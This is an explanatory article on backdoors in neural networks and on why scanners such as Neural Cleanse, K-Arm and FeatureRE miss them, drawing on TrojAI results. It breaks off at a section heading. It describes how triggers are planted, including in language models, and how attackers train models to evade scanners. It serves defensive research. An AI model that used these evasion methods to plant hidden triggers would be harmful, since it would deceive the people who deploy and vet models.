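# Why neural network backdoors are hard to find by scanning

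## What a backdoor is and what a scanner must decide

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be any property the attacker chose in advance, such as a sticker on a road sign or an odd phrase in a sentence. On all other inputs the model works normally, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. This is a practical problem because many organisations do not train their own neural networks. They hire a contractor, or download a trained network from a public repository and adapt it, and in both cases they receive a large file of numbers whose history they cannot check. A scanner is a procedure that takes a trained model and judges whether it contains a backdoor. Scanners find some kinds of backdoor and miss others, usually depending on what each scanner assumes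 about the backdoor.

### A definition by behaviour

Take a classifier f, a function that assigns each input x (a photograph, say) to one class from a fixed list. Let A be the operation that adds the trigger to an input, and let t be the target class, the output that the attacker wants. Then f contains a backdoor if both of these hold:

- f(x) is the correct class for nearly all clean inputs x;
- f(A(x)) = t for nearly all inputs x whose correct class is something other than t.

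Strictly, a backdoor also has to be somebody's doing, and neither condition captures that.

For the simplest triggers, A pastes the trigger onto the image. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, describe this using a mask, a grid of zeros and ones as large as the image. Pixels where the mask is 1 take the trigger's value, and the rest stay unchanged. A softer version sets those pixels to λ·v + (1 − λ)·x, where v is the trigger's pixel, x is the original pixel and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.2, the trigger is a faint overlay. *TROJANZOO*, a test platform for backdoor attacks and defences by Pang, Zhang and colleagues, also allows patterns that change with the image.

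The definition does not restrict how the network produces the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of planted triggers that make language models switch from English to French or German, similarly observes that such backdoors are easy to define by what they do, but that their mechanism is much less clear. This makes scanning difficult, because a scanner does not have the trigger and must rely on the mechanism or on the model's behaviour on inputs the attacker never altered.

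### How an attacker plants one

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard example in *BadNets*. They started with a network that finds traffic signs in road images and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To plant the backdoor, they copied some of the training images, pasted a picture about the size of a Post-it note onto the bottom of each sign, and labelled the stickered stop signs "speed limit". They then trained the network on the originals and the copies together. Training favours weights that match the labels on both the ordinary signs and the mislabelled copies, and the sticker distinguishes the two.

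Gu and colleagues tried three stickers. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the sticker was a yellow square, 93.7% when it was a flower, and 94.2% when it was a bomb. Average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 90.2% and 87.1% respectively, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network, so a buyer who tested the model on clean images would probably have accepted it. In the bomb version, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell more sharply, from 88.3% to 76.3%, but a class can be weak for many innocent reasons. The researchers also put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

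Retraining did not remove the backdoor. After a backdoored network was adapted from US to Swedish signs using only clean Swedish images, it classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger.

Poisoned training data is the most common route, but *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes two others. An attacker who has the finished weights can edit them directly. BadEdit, one method for doing this, needs only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and often reaches success rates near 100% on the language models its developers tested. An attacker can also alter the architecture, which determines which computations feed into which, by adding a branch that stays inactive until the trigger appears. Such a branch does not depend on learned weights. Childress and colleagues report that Langford and colleagues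 wiped all the weights of a network with such a branch and retrained it on clean images. The attack still worked 96.2% of the time, while a BadNets-style backdoor worked less than 2% of the time after the same treatment.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US research programme TrojAI, describes altered wiring as comparatively easy to catch, because a buyer can check the network's definition against the published architecture. That helps only if someone checks, and in a user study by Langford's group, only 37% of the professional reviewers noticed an added sub-network. A backdoor in the weights can't be found this way because it leaves the architecture unchanged, and most scanner research concerns that case.

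### Three jobs called detection

Researchers use "detection" for three different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. Guo and colleagues write each task as a function Det that returns yes or no, and the tasks differ in the inputs Det takes.

Det(training example) is the task of finding poisoned data. The defender controls the training, or at least has the training set, which contains the mislabelled stop signs with stickers.

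Det(input) filters the inputs to a model in use. Here too the defender has access to the trigger, since the attacker has to present it to gain anything. A well-known filter, STRIP, blends each incoming image with other images and measures the entropy of the resulting predictions, which is roughly how much they vary. Predictions for an ordinary image change with the blend, but those for a triggered image tend to stay on the target class, so, as *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) explains, low entropy is the warning sign. The filter has to be fast, and it can detect an attack only once the attack is under way.

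A scanner must decide whether a trained model contains a backdoor. The defender running it has neither the training set nor the trigger. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) gives two realistic cases: a person who uses an app with a classifier inside it, and an organisation with an old system whose training data has been lost. Some defenders can inspect the network's weights and internal computations (white-box access), while others can only send inputs and observe outputs (black-box access). Many methods also assume that the defender has a small set of clean, labelled examples, too few to train a replacement model.

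Scanning is hard mainly because the defender doesn't know the trigger. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) notes that a defender without the training data does not know what the attacker's pattern looks like, and that trying every pattern is infeasible. Even a 3 by 3 patch of grey pixels, with 256 possible shades each, can take about 5 × 10²¹ forms, not counting its possible positions in the image.

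### What a signature is

Antivirus software traditionally detects malware by searching files for an exact match to a signature, a string of bytes copied from a known piece of malware. This method does not work on network weights. Training starts from random weights, so two networks with the same architecture, data and backdoor end up with different weights and share no string that identifies the backdoor.

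A backdoor signature is therefore only a measurable regularity that researchers have seen in models they backdoored themselves. In one example, which Pang and colleagues list as the rationale of several scanners, an abnormally small change to the input pushes images from every other class into the target class. A scanner flags a model with the regularity as suspect because past backdoored models showed it more often than clean ones. An attacker can evade such a scanner with a backdoor that lacks the regularity, and a clean model that happens to have it will set off a false alarm.

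Scanners for altered architectures work more like antivirus scanners. Protect AI's Guardian, for example, applies fixed, named rules to the architecture in a model file. Childress and colleagues still treat the architectural backdoors it reports as only suspected, because no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the dormant branches it flagged.

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below and computes a new list, in which each number is the activation of one unit. A typical unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. With inputs 0.5 and 1.0, weights 2 and −1, and a constant of 0.3, the activation is 1.0 − 1.0 + 0.3 = 0.3. If the first input drops to 0.1, the total is −0.5 and the activation is 0.

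A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each of the numbers it depends on changes. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the network's score for "speed limit" by 0.02, the gradient at that pixel is 2. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights. A scanner with white-box access can instead compute gradients with respect to the pixels and use them to search for a trigger.

*BadNets* shows that a backdoor's signature can vary between networks. In a backdoored handwritten-digit classifier, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that responded specifically to the trigger. They found no such filters in their traffic-sign networks, so a rule based on the digit network would have failed there. Instead, they found three groups of units in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan the image for local patterns) that were active only when the sticker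 was present. They found these groups by comparing activations on clean and triggered images, which a scanner cannot do.

The Trigger-in-the-Haystack scanner for language models (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) relies on the premise that a model trained on poisoned text may memorise the trigger and reproduce it when generating freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 free generations was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered one backdoor and only the scanner's sampling step. But a trigger that is a manner of writing gives the model no fixed string to memorise, and this kind of change can remove the signature a scanner looks for.

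### Scoring attacks and scanners

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. If the model classifies 903 of 1,000 stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, the rate is 90.3%. Guo and colleagues exclude images of the target class, because even a model without a backdoor would classify a real speed-limit sign as one, and this would be counted as a success.

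A scanner's false-positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. A scanner that flags 10 of 200 clean models has a rate of 5%. Whether that is tolerable depends on how rare backdoors are. Suppose one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner never misses a backdoor. At a 5% rate, a user who scans 1,000 models gets one correct alarm and about 50 false ones.

Most scanners output a score, and the user has to choose the threshold above which a model counts as suspect. A lower threshold catches more backdoors but raises more false alarms. ROC-AUC measures a scanner's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the scanner scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one. If two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the backdoored model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC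 is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. ROC-AUC does not provide the threshold a user still needs to judge a single model.

### The TrojAI programme

Much of the evidence on scanners comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced in 2019 and started in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. They assume that a buyer has a model built by a third party and needs an automated tool to vet it before use.

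The work proceeded in rounds, each with a new batch of clean and backdoored models for one kind of task. The first round, in June 2020, covered image classification. Later rounds covered text classification, object detection, reinforcement learning, malware detection and, from 2024, large language models. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models in all, about half of them backdoored. The largest has 9 billion parameters.

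NIST gave competing teams a set of training models to build their scanners on, but kept the test models on its own machines. Each team submitted its scanner as a self-contained software package. NIST ran it on a virtual machine with no network connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard, which outside teams could also enter. Running the scanners itself let NIST keep people from studying the test models by hand. Teams could still resubmit roughly every 12 hours and adjust their scanners towards whatever scored best, so NIST held back a further set of models to measure this overfitting.

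At first the leaderboard ranked scanners by cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers very heavily. Teams put a lot of effort into moving their probabilities away from 0 and 1 to avoid this penalty, and the programme eventually switched to ROC-AUC.

The scores need careful interpretation, partly because later rounds were much smaller. The June 2020 round had 1,000 training and 100 test models, while the April 2024 language-model round had 12 of each. If half of those 12 test models were backdoored, ranking just one backdoored model below all the clean ones would lower a scanner's ROC-AUC by 0.17. The test team also left out models that weren't accurate enough, because scanners kept mistaking ordinary misclassification for a trojan. This was sensible for an experiment, but it probably makes false alarms look rarer than they would be among models of ordinary quality from a public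 repository.

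## Reconstructing the trigger by optimisation

A defender who does not have the trigger can try to work it out from the model. In trigger inversion, the defender picks one class and searches for the smallest change that, when added to any clean image, makes the model output that class. If the class is the target of a backdoor, a very small change should be enough. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) presented a scanner built on this idea, and many later scanners for image models use a version of its search.

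Searching for the smallest change that sends every image to a given class can reveal a backdoor because a planted trigger puts an upper bound on that change for its target class. Suppose the trigger covers 16 pixels and sends every image to "speed limit". The smallest change with that effect can't be larger than 16 pixels, because the trigger itself is one such change. Classes without a planted trigger usually need many more pixels. To have every image classified as a stop sign, for example, the change has to add enough of a stop sign to outweigh what is already in each image. But the bound applies only to the target class. It does not guarantee that clean classes need large changes, or that a search will find the smallest change.

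### Searching for a mask and a pattern

Wang and colleagues build a candidate trigger from a pattern d, a full-size image that holds its colours, and a mask m like the ones described earlier, except that each pixel has its own blending value between 0 and 1. Adding the candidate to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·d

The search needs the in-between values because gradients only help with quantities that can change by small amounts.

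For each class t, the scanner looks for the m and d that minimise

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images. Here f(x′) stands for the probabilities that the model assigns to the classes. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability for class t, so it is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The size |m| is the sum of all the mask's values, and λ sets how heavily size counts.

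At each step, the scanner adds the current candidate to a batch of clean images, runs the model, computes the gradient of the total with respect to every value in m and d, and moves each value slightly in the direction that lowers the total. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the model still put more than 99% of the images with the candidate added in class t. The search therefore ends with about the smallest mask it could find that meets this threshold. The scanner repeats this for every class and records the size of each mask.

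The reconstructed trigger may not look like the attacker's. In four models with BadNets-style backdoors, Wang and colleagues reconstructed triggers that were in the right place and somewhat smaller than the originals, for example 14.7 versus 16 in a traffic-sign model. They also tested a face-recognition model whose attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular internal units. The planted trigger was a square of size 3,481, but the search produced a mask of size 311 in a different part of the image. The model evidently responded to patterns other than the planted one, and the search found a much smaller one.

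This mismatch does not harm detection, because a smaller mask stands out more, but it does matter for repair. Switching off 30% of the units in one layer of that model, chosen using the reconstructed trigger, reduced that trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

### Deciding which mask is too small

No single mask size separates clean classes from target classes in every model, because the sizes depend on the images and on how different the classes are. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the classes of one model with each other. It takes the median mask size, then each class's distance from that median, and then the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD. The score of a class is

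|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The scanner flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its score exceeds 2.

Suppose a ten-class model gives mask sizes of 98, 102, 95, 105, 100, 97, 103, 99, 101 and 30. The median is 99.5. The distances from it are 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 5.5, 0.5, 2.5, 3.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 69.5, and their median is 2.5. The last class scores 69.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5), or about 18.8, and no other class scores above 1.5. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the last class would score only about 3, because its extreme size would lower the mean and inflate the standard deviation.

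Wang and colleagues tried the test on six backdoored models, which recognised handwritten digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had a class that scored above 3, while the clean versions stayed below 2. In the face model with 1,283 classes, the scanner also flagged 23 classes that nobody had attacked.

The threshold of 2 is a rule of thumb. Wang and colleagues justify it by saying that a score above 2 has a more than 95% chance of being a true outlier, but that reasoning applies to one class at a time. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of classes would fall that far below the median by chance, or about one class per clean model with 43 classes. The clean models in the experiment produced fewer false alarms than this, so their mask sizes must have had few extreme values at the low end, which may not be true of other models.

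The test also works only if most classes are clean. Suppose an attacker backdoors five of the ten classes, and the mask sizes are 28, 29, 30, 31, 32, 95, 98, 100, 102 and 105. The median is now 63.5, which is far from every class, and the MAD is 34.5. The smallest mask scores 0.69, so the scanner flags nothing. In real models the test can fail when a smaller share of the classes is backdoored. With a 43-class traffic-sign model, Wang and colleagues found that it became unreliable once more than eight classes had a backdoor. The search still produced a smaller mask for every target class than for any clean class, so a person looking at the masks could have seen the problem even though the outlier score did not show it.

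### Why the test cannot work with two classes

In a model with two classes, the median always lies halfway between the two mask sizes. Call the sizes a and b, with a smaller than b. The median is (a + b)/2, so both classes are (b − a)/2 away from it. The MAD is the median of two equal distances, so it is also (b − a)/2. Dividing one by the other leaves 1/1.4826, and both classes score 0.674 whatever their masks. Sizes of 5 and 5,000 give the same score as sizes of 99 and 100. (If the two sizes are exactly equal, the score is 0/0 and has no value.)

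*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proves that the scanner will pass any two-class model as clean, even if the search has reconstructed the trigger perfectly. This is a serious gap, since many security classifiers have two classes, such as malicious and harmless. A third class makes detection possible but not reliable, because the smallest mask scores above 2 only if the gap between it and the middle mask is at least about three times the gap between the middle mask and the largest.

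### Failures on deeper networks

Qiu and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse on larger networks, using triggers that it should have handled easily. Each trigger was a white square or triangle that covered 3.5% of the image and worked on images of every class. They trained one clean and one backdoored model for each combination of four architectures and two datasets, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). The attack success rate was above 99% in every backdoored model.

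The scanner classified both the clean and the backdoored model correctly in one of the eight combinations, VGG19 on CIFAR-10. VGG19, which has 19 layers, was included for comparison with ResNet101, Inceptionv4 and ResNeXt152, which have 101 to 152. In five combinations, including ResNet101 on CIFAR-10, the backdoored model scored below 2 and passed as clean. In the other two, VGG19 and ResNet101 on traffic signs, the scanner flagged both models.

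The number of weights does not explain this pattern, because ResNeXt152 has fewer than VGG19 (33.2 million against 39.0 million). Qiu and colleagues suspect that deeper networks have more abstract features, which make the search harder. Their results partly support this, because the triggers reconstructed from deeper networks looked less like the planted shape and more like parts of the target class.

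The study used only one model of each kind per combination, so it can't show how often Neural Cleanse fails on deep networks. VGG19 also differs from the other three in how its layers connect, so depth may not be the only cause. Even so, Qiu and colleagues judged Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three scanners they examined.

### The cost of trying every class

Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each class. On the face model with 1,283 classes, a search took 14.6 seconds on average and the whole scan took 5.2 hours. For more complicated face models with 2,622 classes, Wang and colleagues report that a full scan could take up to 17 days.

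Some backdoors act only on images of one source class. For example, a sticker might turn stop signs into speed-limit signs but have no effect on other signs. A search for one mask that works on all images can miss such a backdoor, so the scanner has to search every pair of source and target classes, which takes much longer. Wang and colleagues did this successfully on a digit classifier. But N classes form N × (N − 1) pairs, which is 90 for ten digits and 1,806 for 43 traffic signs. The 1,283-class face model has about 1.64 million pairs, and searching them all at 14.6 seconds each would take nine months.

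A scanner can save time by running every search briefly and finishing only the promising ones. Wang and colleagues kept the 100 classes with the smallest masks after about ten iterations, added 100 random classes to estimate the normal spread, and cut the face-model scan from 5.2 hours to 1.3. This works only if the target class already has a fairly small mask when the scanner makes its choice. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, describe a 14-class TrojAI model where it would fail. The target's mask was still larger than most others after ten steps, so a scanner that kept only the five classes with the smallest masks would have dropped it. Early selection averaged 58% accuracy on the models they tested from the first four TrojAI rounds.

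K-Arm, their alternative, keeps every option open. Its name comes from the multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines (arms) with unknown payouts. Here each arm is the search for one class or one pair of classes. The scanner first gives every arm two short rounds of optimisation. After that, it advances one arm at a time, and 70% of the time it picks the arm with the highest value of

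(first mask size − current mask size) / time spent + 100,000 / current mask size

(The published formula reverses the first subtraction, which would favour masks that don't shrink and contradicts the accompanying explanation.) In the other 30% of rounds, the method picks an arm at random, so that arms that make slow progress at first can still be selected.

The first term rewards fast shrinking and matters most early in the search. If a mask has shrunk from 20,000 to 14,000 in 60 seconds, the first term is 100 and the second is about 7. Once the mask is down to 400, the second term is 250. The search for a clean class often makes quick progress and then stalls, and the scanner then moves on to other classes.

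Scanning stops when some mask is small enough or time runs out. K-Arm then compares the smallest mask with a fixed limit, 300 for TrojAI models and 350 for models trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. This avoids the outlier test, which works poorly with two classes. But someone has to choose the limit for each kind of image, and Shen and colleagues studied its effect using 40 models they already knew to be clean or backdoored.

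Reese and colleagues put the reduction in scanning time at 62 to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, a scanner that starts its search from suspicious internal units. The reduction grows with the number of searches. In the first TrojAI round, where models had only five classes, Shen and colleagues found that K-Arm took 276 seconds per model and Neural Cleanse took 624, a reduction of 56%. In the next three rounds, Neural Cleanse took more than 30,000 seconds per model, while the full version of K-Arm took 204 to 341, a reduction of about 99%.

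Scheduling accounts for only part of this. Over those three rounds, scheduling alone averaged 1,773 seconds and 79% accuracy. Adding a preliminary filter cut the time to 138 seconds with almost no loss of accuracy. A further check, meant to avoid false alarms on classes that look alike, raised accuracy to 89% but increased the time to 278 seconds.

A model trained on poisoned data also learns to associate the ordinary content of the mislabelled images with the target class, so it tends to score that class higher even on clean images. The filter therefore drops any class whose score is rarely among the top quarter, which reduced 1,000 candidate classes to 20 on ImageNet.

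An attacker who knows about the filter can train against it. Shen and colleagues added a penalty that held down the target's score on clean images, and K-Arm's detection rate on ten CIFAR-10 models fell from 100% to 70%, and to 40% with a stronger penalty. But the penalty also lowered the models' accuracy on clean images from 80.0% to 71.4%, and to 65.5% when it was stronger.

Running the optimisation for longer doesn't always identify the true target either. Shen and colleagues followed the searches in 100 backdoored models from each of the four rounds. The true target had the smallest mask in 60 to 70% of them after the first two rounds of optimisation. By the end this had risen to about 90%, but in the other 10% another class still had a smaller mask.

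### Making the search itself better

Part of the trouble is that the formula multiplies two unknowns, the mask and the pattern. The gradient for a pixel's pattern is proportional to its mask value, so at a mask value of 0.05 the gradient is a twentieth of what it would be at 1, and the colour hardly changes. Changing the mask has little effect where the pattern's colour is close to the image's own. In 2022, Tao, Shen and colleagues argued in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* that this product leaves the search stuck in local optima, solutions that no small step can improve although better ones exist elsewhere.

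The size penalty also contributes because it adds up mask values. 700 pixels at 0.05 receive the same penalty as 35 pixels at full strength, so the search often produces a faint pattern across much of the image. When Tao and colleagues used the Neural Cleanse search to make a clean CIFAR-10 model classify planes as dogs, the resulting pattern changed 725 of the image's 1,024 pixels and succeeded on 66% of test images. Removing the faintest changes did not solve the problem, since the success rate fell quickly once only about 150 pixels remained.

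One method reconstructs the trigger without a mask. It gives each pixel two unknowns, one for brightening and one for darkening, and passes each through a tanh curve, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. One flat end represents no change and the other the largest possible change, so the search can settle at either. A single curve from full darkening to full brightening would be steepest at no change, so few pixels would stay unchanged. The penalty adds up the changes over all pixels. On the plane-to-dog task, the search found a trigger that changed 39 pixels and succeeded on 83% of test images.

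Detection improved much less. When Tao and colleagues put their search into K-Arm and ran it on 300 TrojAI models, accuracy rose by 2% from near 90%. A poor search was therefore probably not the main reason for K-Arm's remaining errors on the small solid shapes used as triggers in that test. The new search helped more with triggers that distort the whole image, some of which the Neural Cleanse search had missed. Like the older methods, it still needs clean sample images. Because all these searches follow gradients, they depend on how smoothly the model's output changes near the trigger, which an attacker can influence during training.

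### Results in TrojAI

Reese and colleagues list the ROC-AUC of trigger inversion for three teams, led by Purdue University, the research institute SRI International and Indiana University Bloomington. The scores for vision models were as follows.

| Round | Task | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
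| December 2020 | Image classification | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | Image classification | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | – | – |
| September 2022 | Image classification | – | 0.86 | – |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 | – | – |

Purdue's and SRI's scores were generally high and consistent, which is how Reese and colleagues describe the scores overall. But in February 2021 Indiana's entry scored 0.61 on a round where SRI's reached 0.93, so it ranked the models only somewhat better than chance. Its probabilities were also poor. Indiana's cross-entropy in its three rounds was 6.19, 1.54 and 1.35, all worse than the 0.69 a scanner would get by answering "50%" for every model. How well inversion works depends a great deal on how a team implements it.

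The table probably overstates how well inversion works, because it covers only the 17 rounds, a little more than half of the programme, in which inversion reached what Reese and colleagues call acceptable performance. Some scores also depend on more than inversion. TopoTrigger, an SRI method for image classifiers, reconstructs many candidate triggers and passes their shape, colour and effect to a meta-classifier. TrojAI's large supply of labelled models made it possible to train that meta-classifier. Outside vision, the scores range from 0.71 for a model that detects malicious network traffic to 1.00 in two reinforcement-learning rounds and one small language-model round. But the two perfect reinforcement-learning scores are weak evidence for inversion, because the method that SRI describes for those tasks does not explicitly reconstruct a trigger.

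The search grows with the task, as in object detection. An object detector proposes many boxes in an image and gives each one a class, so the scanner must consider which object the trigger affects, which class it changes to and which box changes. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, took an average of 50 hours per model, while the time limit was ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN starts with all the boxes, keeps only those that respond most strongly, and finishes in a few hundred seconds. It also restricts the search to polygonal triggers, because attackers who target real objects mostly use patches.

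Reese and colleagues note that inversion needs a lot of computation and careful tuning to find a meaningful pattern, and that it can struggle when several triggers lead to the same target class. Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that multiple triggers are more of a problem for repair than for detection. They planted nine triggers in a traffic-sign model, each a white square in a different position in the image, all with the same target class. One pass of scanning and retraining found and removed only one trigger, but three passes reduced the success rate of each of the nine to below 5%.

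Inversion also assumes that the trigger is consistent and small in feature space, the space of activations at an internal layer. Triggers that are large, change from image to image or resemble ordinary image content can break these assumptions, and the target class may then need as large a mask as any other class.

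## Triggers with no fixed shape, size or place

In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, a 3 by 3 patch has 900 possible positions, because its top-left corner can be in any of 30 rows and 30 columns. A computer can try them all in moments. If the trigger may cover any set of pixels, each of the 1,024 pixels is either in the mask or outside it. That gives 2^1,024 possible masks, a number with 309 digits, before counting the choice of colours.

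A scanner that follows gradients doesn't have to try masks one by one, but it still needs a rule for what counts as a trigger. If any change to the image counted, every model would have a trigger, since even a network without a backdoor changes its prediction when a whole photograph of a stop sign is replaced with one of a speed-limit sign. So a scanner has to assume a form for the trigger, and a clean result applies only to triggers of that form. Neural Cleanse and the methods derived from it assume a small, fixed pattern that covers the same pixels in every image.

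### Which assumption each trigger breaks

Some triggers are large. A blended trigger is a faint picture, such as a cartoon cat, laid over the whole photograph. A reflection trigger looks like the reflection in a photograph taken through a window. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) examines reflection triggers along with several other kinds. Neural Cleanse works because the planted trigger puts an upper bound on the mask size of the target class. A picture blended over all 1,024 pixels at a fifth of full strength has a mask size of about 205. If the clean classes of the same model need masks of about 100, that bound does not ensure that the target class has a smaller mask than they do.

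In the earlier ten-class example, the target class had a mask size of 30 and the others had sizes from 95 to 105. If the trigger instead covers the image, the smallest mask the search can find for the target class might be 96. The median would stay at 99.5 and the median absolute deviation at 2.5, so the target class would score 3.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5), or about 0.9, and pass. One of the clean classes, with a mask size of 95, would score 1.2 and look more suspicious than the target.

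Colour filters and warping cause a different problem, because no choice of mask m and pattern d can reproduce them on all images. The formula (1 − m)·x + m·d mixes each pixel's old red, green and blue values separately with those of a fixed colour. A filter that turns a photograph grey computes each pixel's new red value partly from its old green and blue values. Warping shifts the contents of the image slightly, as if it were printed on rubber and stretched, so each pixel takes its new value from a neighbour.

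With input-specific triggers, a second network produces a separate pattern for each image, and a pattern made for one image may not work on another. Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern that works on a whole batch of images, but the attacker hasn't planted one.

The trigger can also be an ordinary object or scene. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) tested models that misclassify a ram only when it is standing in a green meadow. Liu and colleagues describe a model that classifies a cat as a bird when the picture also contains a butterfly. The butterfly can vary in kind and size, so its pixels have little in common from one image to the next. Nothing in the photograph looks out of place, so checking for a visible anomaly doesn't reveal the trigger.

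Finally, a model with two inputs can have a trigger in two parts. Suppose a model answers questions about pictures, and gives the attacker's answer only if the picture contains a certain patch and the question contains a certain word. A scanner that changes only the picture or only the question won't activate the backdoor, because the other part of the trigger is missing. Running a separate image search for each word in a vocabulary of 30,000 would be impractical, so a scanner has to optimise the picture and the question together.

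### What happens to the older scanners

Liu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse, ABS and K-Arm had an accuracy of only 0.5 to 0.7 on complex triggers. About half of the models were clean, so guessing would score about 0.5.

Even when Liu and colleagues gave the scanner ABS the trigger-size limit that suited it best, it scored only 55 to 68% on reflections and 58 to 70% on mixtures of ordinary objects. On CIFAR-10 models with mixture triggers, it caught 16 of 20 backdoored models but also flagged 13 of 20 clean ones. On face-recognition models, it flagged only four of 20 clean models but missed eight of 20 backdoored ones. The triggers reconstructed from clean and backdoored models overlap in size, so changing the limit mostly reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Liu and colleagues also built a scanner that judges a reconstructed trigger's features as well as its size, and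 it scored 80 to 88%.

A size test can still detect some large triggers. Popovic and colleagues report that, across four datasets, Neural Cleanse detected 68% to 100% of models with blended triggers that worked on every class, but 13% to 51% of models with colour-filter triggers. This is probably because a blended picture is a fixed pattern of pixels, and a small piece of it may be enough to activate the backdoor, whereas a filter has no such piece.

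*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023), by a different team from the one that developed Neural Cleanse, found a similar split. For each group of triggers, the team ran several scanners, including their own, on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models. The first group contains patterns added directly to the pixels, such as patches. The table gives the share of models each scanner classified correctly.

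| Scanner | Pixel patterns | Colour filters | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 95% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| K-Arm | 100% | 50% | 72.5% |
| UNICORN | 95% | 97.5% | 92.5% |

Neural Cleanse caught two of the 20 models backdoored with colour-filter triggers, and K-Arm caught none. Both scanners also rarely flagged clean models, so their scores of about 50% come from labelling nearly every model clean.

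### Searching among activations

A trigger that looks different in every image may still have a constant effect inside the network. The model has to output the target class whatever else the image shows, so some activations must encode the trigger independently of the others. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) introduced a scanner called FeatureRE based on this reasoning.

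FeatureRE cuts the network in two after the last convolutional layer. The lower part turns an image into a list of activations a, and the upper part B turns those activations into a class. The scanner then uses the Neural Cleanse formula on activations instead of pixels, and looks for a mask m and a pattern d such that

B((1 − m)·a + m·d)

is the target class for all clean images. Suppose the layer has four units, the mask selects the third, and d is 6 there. An image with activations (0.2, 1.1, 0.7, 0.4) becomes (0.2, 1.1, 6, 0.4), and one with (0.9, 0, 0.3, 1.5) becomes (0.9, 0, 6, 1.5). All the points with a third value of 6 form a hyperplane, a flat slice through feature space. If the upper part assigns the target class to the whole slice, the third unit acts as a switch.

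Most clean models have switches of this kind too. If a unit raises the score for "speed limit", setting it high enough makes the model predict that class, even though no real image activates the unit that strongly. FeatureRE therefore also trains a small network F that alters images, and sets d to the average activations that the altered images produce in the selected units. F has to keep each image close to the original, and the selected activations can vary only slightly between images. The mask can cover at most 5% of the feature space. The scanner flags a model if the reconstructed trigger succeeds on more than 80% of the images.

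On CIFAR-10, with ten clean images per class, FeatureRE classified 98% of models correctly when the trigger was a BadNets-style patch, 93% for colour filters, 93% for warping and 95% for input-specific triggers. K-Arm classified 100%, 50%, 73% and 55% correctly for the same four. Each percentage is based on 40 models, so one model is worth 2.5 points. When Wang, Mei and colleagues loosened the default limit on how much F could change images during the search, FeatureRE caught all 20 models with input-specific triggers instead of 19, but flagged three clean models instead of one.

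FeatureRE depends on the trigger's activations being separate from the rest, and an attacker who controls training can work against that. Wang, Mei and colleagues trained models with an added penalty for this separation, and FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. The models' accuracy on clean images was also lower, at 87.4% compared with 94.3% for ordinary BadNets models. A buyer who knows what accuracy to expect would notice a drop of seven points, but someone who downloads a model for an unusual task and has nothing to compare it to might not.

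### Learning a space in which the trigger is small

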